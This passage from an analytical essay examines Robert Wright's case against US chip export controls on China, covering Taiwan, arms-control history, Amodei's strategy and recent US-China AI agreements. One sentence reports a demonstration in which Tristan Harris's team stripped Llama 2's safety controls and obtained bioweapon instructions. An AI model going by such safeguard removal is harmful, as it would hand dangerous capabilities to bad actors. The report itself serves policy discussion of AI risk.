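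McKinney and Harris (2024) are much gloomier. They argue that almost everything that once deterred an invasion has weakened, and that China will probably attack within ten years. If they're right, China may be close enough to attacking that a modest change could affect its decision. But they blame developments inside China, Taiwanese politics and the general decline in relations with the United States, so the controls would be only one cause among several.

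Miller questions whether dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China at all. Some people in Taiwan, including its former president Tsai Ing-wen, have called the chip industry a "silicon shield", because an attack would hurt everyone who depends on it. Miller compares this to Germany's bet that buying Russian energy would keep Russia peaceful. Russia went to war anyway and ruined the future of its gas industry. McCallion also thinks Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it believed it was losing its chance to take Taiwan. If dependence on chips never deterred China, the controls didn't remove an important deterrent.

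Economic ties may still help prevent conflict, even though one such shield failed. Christensen (2023) argues in *Mutually Assured Disruption* that manufacturing spread across several countries has helped keep the Asia-Pacific peaceful in recent decades. That fits Wright's second premise, at least for manufacturing as a whole. It is harder to say whether AI chips alone made much difference, especially since they became so valuable only around the time the controls began.

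Wright leaves out the other half of the silicon shield, which is that the United States also depends on Taiwan's chips and so has an extra reason to defend the island. The controls don't weaken that reason and may even strengthen it, since American AI companies are buying so much of what TSMC makes. Miller plays this down because the American commitment to Taiwan is older than the semiconductor industry, but American dependence on the chips at least partly offsets whatever deterrence the controls removed.

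Moving the factories to the United States, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would eventually make an attack on TSMC less useful to China, but it would also give Americans less reason to fight for Taiwan. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They warn that until then, China has a reason to act while an attack would still hurt the United States.

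### How the controls look from Beijing

Taiwan is the most dangerous case of a wider problem Wright sees in American policy, a lack of "cognitive empathy". This is his term for understanding how someone else sees a situation, without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. Governments tend to see their own moves as defensive and a rival's as aggressive, so each responds to a threat the other doesn't think it made.

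In the March 2025 post, Wright only "suspects" that China finds the controls more threatening than Washington realises. Labenz described a talk that fits this suspicion, given by a former national security official at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024. The official spoke about building an American lead in AI and holding China down, partly through chip restrictions. When Labenz asked how China would respond, the official admitted to having no good answer. This was only one speaker at one conference, and a government can understand that a policy will alarm its rival and still think it worthwhile.

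The minerals dispute of October 2025 is a better test. At the end of September, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on the list. This "50% rule" affected a great many Chinese companies at once, during a trade truce, though in Washington it could be seen as closing an obvious loophole that let listed companies buy restricted goods through subsidiaries.

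On 9 October, China announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many other components. The controls covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. At the end of the month he met Xi in South Korea, and the two sides agreed to suspend the 50% rule and the new mineral controls for a year.

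Wright and Triolo discussed the dispute while it was going on, in *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown* (2025). One chapter of the episode is titled "The real escalation: America's '50% rule'", and another treats US policy toward China as a "cognitive empathy failure". The timing gives this reading some support, since Trump was planning to meet Xi within weeks and his administration would hardly have issued the rule then if it had expected China to react as it did.

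But China had already restricted rare earths that April, in response to Trump's tariffs, so the 50% rule may have been more of an occasion than a cause. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, writing before the October dispute, saw the earlier restrictions as a sign that Beijing was becoming more willing to escalate. They also thought its economic leverage might fade, which could push it toward more drastic steps. The outcome in October was more encouraging, since each country found that the other could hurt it badly and they reached a deal within three weeks. Economic dependence seems to have restrained them, much as Wright thinks shared access to TSMC once did.

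For Taiwan itself, Wright proposes a bargain between the American and Chinese presidents. China would promise not to invade or stage threatening military displays for the rest of the American president's term. In return, the American president would send Taiwan no more weapons and try to prevent provocative visits, such as the one Nancy Pelosi made as speaker of the House. This could ease Beijing's fear that an invasion gets harder every year, which McCallion also considers a reason China might attack sooner. The risk is that American weapons help deter an invasion, and without new ones Taiwan would be easier to take if China broke its promise.

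## Whether the controls make agreement on AI harder

Wright was linking the chip controls to AI governance by March 2023, five months after they began. The Biden administration seemed to take only one AI risk seriously, Wright wrote in *Earthling* (2023): that China would use the technology to win a struggle between democracy and autocracy. The controls followed from that view, and they had "deepened the Cold War and so made meaningful global dialogue even less likely". The full argument has four premises:

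1. The gravest dangers from AI cross borders.
2. Containing them requires the United States and China to work together.
3. The two countries won't work together closely enough while each is trying to win a contest for supremacy.
4. The chip controls deepen that contest.

In June 2023, Wright's *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* called for a turn toward engagement as large as the change George Kennan prompted in 1947 with an article on "containing" the Soviet Union. The essay also ran in the Washington Post. The main reason for the turn, according to a summary of that version, Wright's *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (2023), is that international rules for AI would need intrusive monitoring and regular revision, which are hard to arrange during a cold war. When Trump agreed to sell China the H200 in December 2025, Wright returned to the argument in NonZero Newsletter's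 *The China Chip Rorschach Test* and added a proposal.

### Dangers that cross borders

The December 2025 article gives the example of a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Even if the United States regulated its AI companies so well that nobody could build a bioweapon there, somebody in a country with laxer rules could build one, and the virus could reach the United States by plane.

Wright considers AI and biotechnology more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because small groups or even individuals could do enormous damage with them. *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!* (Wright, 2023) mentions a demonstration that the campaigner Tristan Harris described to US senators. For $800 and a few hours' work, Harris's team stripped the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and got it to produce instructions for a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive,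 Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly replied that the instructions were already on the internet. Llama is American, so the lax country in Wright's example could just as well be the United States. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish models for anyone to download, so Americans have a direct interest in how China regulates them.

Even an agreement between the US and China wouldn't be enough. In August 2023 Wright praised an article in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that AI governance "can have no gaps". By that standard, a third country could undermine a US-China agreement. Countries can also do a good deal to protect themselves without an agreement, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. That makes cooperation with China somewhat less urgent, though still well worth having.

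Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk doubts that the comparison with a pandemic works for hacking. He said in 2026 that states want to break into each other's systems and that no dialogue will change that. Wright answered with two cases in which both countries lose. A terrorist group might get hold of an AI hacker that copies itself across borders, or one government might mistake a computer failure for the start of a cyberattack and retaliate. Schneider is probably right that the two governments won't give up spying, but they could still agree to keep such tools away from terrorists, or to call each other before retaliating.

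### Organic transparency

Bremmer and Suleyman hoped that the United States and China could cooperate on AI while remaining rivals in most other things. Wright thought this wasn't radical enough, and in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* he asks why the danger wouldn't outweigh everything else the two countries are arguing about, if it is as great as Bremmer and Suleyman believe.

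Wright wants a broad détente partly because an AI agreement would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but from the outside a data centre looks much the same whether it is running a chatbot or training something a treaty bans. Wright accepts that tense rivals can make some deals while they compete. But he told Rozenshtein in June 2026 that a few separate agreements probably won't be enough, and that governments will also need what he calls organic transparency, meaning what countries learn about each other through close, friendly contact.

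His example, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, is how the United States saw France and Britain during the Cold War. Americans were fairly sure that neither ally was secretly preparing something hostile, because so many people travelled and so many companies did business between the countries that somebody would have noticed.

This probably wouldn't work as well with China. American and Chinese virologists had worked together for years before 2020, yet Americans still can't establish how Covid-19 began. Friendly contact would probably reveal roughly what Chinese companies are building, but much less about a secret military project. Britain and France were also allies facing a common enemy, so trust may have led to the contact as much as the other way round.

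In the same conversation, Labenz brought up a more technical approach, in which chips could report where they are and perhaps whether a data centre is using them to train a model or to run one. Labenz thinks such schemes still need serious engineering. They would also give Wright another reason to dislike the controls. The United States could require reporting features in the Nvidia chips that China buys but not in Huawei's, so the controls would make this checking harder if they push China toward Huawei.

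### Four factions

The December 2025 article sorts influential American opinion on AI into four factions, and Wright says none of their views makes sense to him.

| Faction | View of the H200 sales | Wright's objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Carefree accelerationists", such as David Sacks, then the White House AI "czar" | In favour, since faster AI is better | The effects of social media should have made them less sure that society can absorb abrupt change |
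| "China-hawk accelerationists" | Against, since the United States must also beat China | They are wrong about speed and about China |
| The AI safety community | Mostly against | The dangers they fear call for cooperation that a race prevents |
| Other China hawks | Against | They can't say what the United States should do with its lead |

Wright spends longest on the safety community, whose fears he largely shares. Its members want governments to be able to hold back a dangerous technology. But a government that relies on rapid progress in AI to stay ahead of a rival will find that very hard, especially if the rival is doing the same. *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (Wright, 2026), a July 2026 podcast with Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, returned to the subject in a chapter called "Why so many China-hawk AI-safety-hawks?"

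Wright's main example in December was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written that the H200 decision would give away much of America's AI edge for "30 pieces of silver". Mowshowitz also wrote that AI would be central to economic, military and strategic supremacy "regardless of what other dangers and opportunities AI might present". Wright doesn't see how someone can pursue supremacy and safety together. But someone can consistently fear that AI will escape human control and also care which government has more of it in the meantime. Wright also has his own reason to object to the terms of the decision, because Trump eased the controls in return for a tariff when he could have asked China for help with AI safety.

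### Amodei's case for a lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a fuller answer to Wright, with an end game that includes a bargain. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition uses AI to become militarily superior and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Eventually, even the adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

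Amodei fears what an autocratic government could do with powerful AI. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of him, lists possibilities he has raised, including swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets and a worldwide dictatorship that can watch everyone. Wright replies that people in Washington assume, without much argument, that China wants to impose its system on other countries. He suspects that Americans are partly projecting their own habits. That's a fair challenge, but a government could abuse overwhelming power without having planned to, and Wright himself doesn't want China to dominate AI.

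As Labenz understands the thinking at Anthropic, the most dangerous moment will come when AI overtakes people, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could risk slowing down then. Labenz says the hope is for a slowdown of perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, though he doesn't like the odds. This reasoning answers the charge that safety advocates contradict themselves by wanting a lead, because they want it so that developers can be cautious later.

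Wright responds that a rival may attack before the leader gets that far, and he sees this danger over Taiwan. He admits that his own plan also needs a lot to go right. But he asks why, if the handover to smarter machines is so delicate, we shouldn't slow down now and use the time to negotiate.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's discussion of a possible pause in AI development. A pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint, verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, which in practice would have to include both the United States and China. Such a pause therefore depends on the kind of cooperation that Wright thinks a race destroys. Amodei could reply that China will agree to a pause only once it sees that it can't win. Wright and Amodei disagree about how the Chinese government would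 behave under pressure, and neither has strong evidence.

### Arms control during the Cold War

The Cold War is the obvious test of whether rivals for supremacy can cooperate closely, and Wright has used it. In April 2026 he praised Richard Nixon for signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Its rival would then build more missiles, or worry about having to fire them early. The treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union safer by keeping each vulnerable to the other's missiles.

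Wright tells this story to show that restraint can be good for national security, and it does. But it also poses a problem for his claim about supremacy, because throughout that period the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to restrict sales of computers, machine tools and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The June 2023 essay has the same problem. Wright quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who takes hope from the arms control agreements that Washington and Moscow reached while they were in a cold war.

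Wright could reply that 1972 was a time of détente, when Nixon was expanding ordinary trade with the Soviet Union. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder for him to explain. It let each country inspect the other's missile bases and keep inspectors outside a missile factory for years. Earlier that year, it had emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the United States was pressing its allies to enforce the export restrictions more strictly. Mikhail Gorbachev had greatly improved relations by then, which fits Wright's view that the relationship matters, but the improvement didn't require the United States to drop its controls.

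Another treaty from 1972 gives Wright more support. The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme for almost two decades. Germs are much easier to hide than missiles, and AI is probably more like germs in that respect. A treaty may be worth very little if neither rival can see what the other is doing.

The chip controls also differ from the Cold War restrictions in a way that could make a deal harder. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear missiles, so a freeze suited both countries. China is far behind in computing power, and the controls are meant to keep it there, so it has little reason to accept limits that would make its disadvantage permanent. However, China may be especially keen to call off the race if it expects to lose.

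### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders talked about AI even as the US tightened the controls. In November 2023, a month after the second round of controls, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), official work on AI safety had stopped by then, and the halt lasted about two years.

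Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a month later Wright was pleased that Trump was starting to talk to China about AI. When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented computing power took effect. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said there would be "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

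So the controls don't prevent all agreement, but none of these deals limits what either country may build or lets anyone inspect a data centre. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Wright always thought rivals could make limited deals like these, and they are weak evidence of whether rivals can agree to the intrusive monitoring he thinks AI needs.

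There is better evidence that a dispute over one subject can stop talks on another. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. That supports Wright's claim about rivalry in general, but the dispute was over Taiwan, not chips.

The most direct evidence about the chip controls comes from Chinese state media. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke connects this suspicion to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the November chip rule to test the improvement in relations.

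In Shenzhen, though, the more obvious obstacle was Trump. He rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). General calls for cooperation are easy to make, and Xi might feel differently about American inspectors. Still, lifting the controls wouldn't change Trump's mind about regulation. Wright's wider point about the race explains this obstacle better. In March 2023 he cited a Microsoft executive who had told the journalist Sigal Samuel that the United States couldn't risk slowing down because it was in "a two-horse race" with China. Fear of China can be used to argue against any rule, at home or abroad, that might slow American companies.

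### Wright's bargain

In the December 2025 article, Wright proposes that the United States relax the controls to the extent that China helps build a framework for international cooperation on AI. He wants to use American leverage "while it lasts" to reach a world where that leverage isn't needed. Washington could, for instance, license better chips in stages as China accepts inspections.

This is a sensible idea, but it changes Wright's case. If the controls did nothing but harm, the United States should lift them at once and ask for nothing in return. If it had lifted them in 2023, when Wright was already calling them draconian, it would have had no controls to bargain with. The controls also stay in place during the bargaining, along with whatever danger they add over Taiwan.

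Wright also grants that selling advanced chips to China "will probably accelerate AI development", and he wants AI to develop more slowly. So by his own standards the controls do some good, though perhaps not much. Nvidia has trouble meeting American demand, so some of the chips sold to China would otherwise go to American companies, and the controls might hardly change the world's total computing power.

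Wright can hold all these views consistently if his real objection is to controls that the United States won't bargain away. A restriction that the United States will lift in exchange for cooperation could help end the contest, whereas one meant to keep China behind indefinitely prolongs it. That is a weaker position than calling the chip war "self-defeating", and it brings him closer to Amodei, who also wants to use an advantage in chips to get an agreement. But Wright would start bargaining now and wants neither country to dominate, while Amodei would wait until the democracies were clearly superior.

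China already limits imports of the H200, so it might not want what Washington is willing to offer. Beijing would probably value newer Nvidia chips and the best chipmaking machines much more, but Washington least wants to sell those. China could also stop cooperating after the chips arrived. The United States couldn't take them back, although it could stop further shipments and servicing.

Thorbecke recommends almost the opposite of Wright's bargain. She wants the two governments to keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that neither uses existential risks as leverage. If the United States offered concessions in return for cooperation on safety, China would have a reason to withhold help it might otherwise give for its own protection. She is probably right about modest steps such as an incident channel, since both countries gain from a warning and neither gives up much.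 Opening data centres to foreign inspectors is a much bigger sacrifice, and China would probably ask for something in return.

Wright thought in December 2025 that the kind of cooperation he favors was "basically out of the question" while Trump was president. Trump has since gone further in talks with Xi than Wright's comment suggested he would, but he hasn't offered to trade the controls for anything like the framework Wright has in mind.
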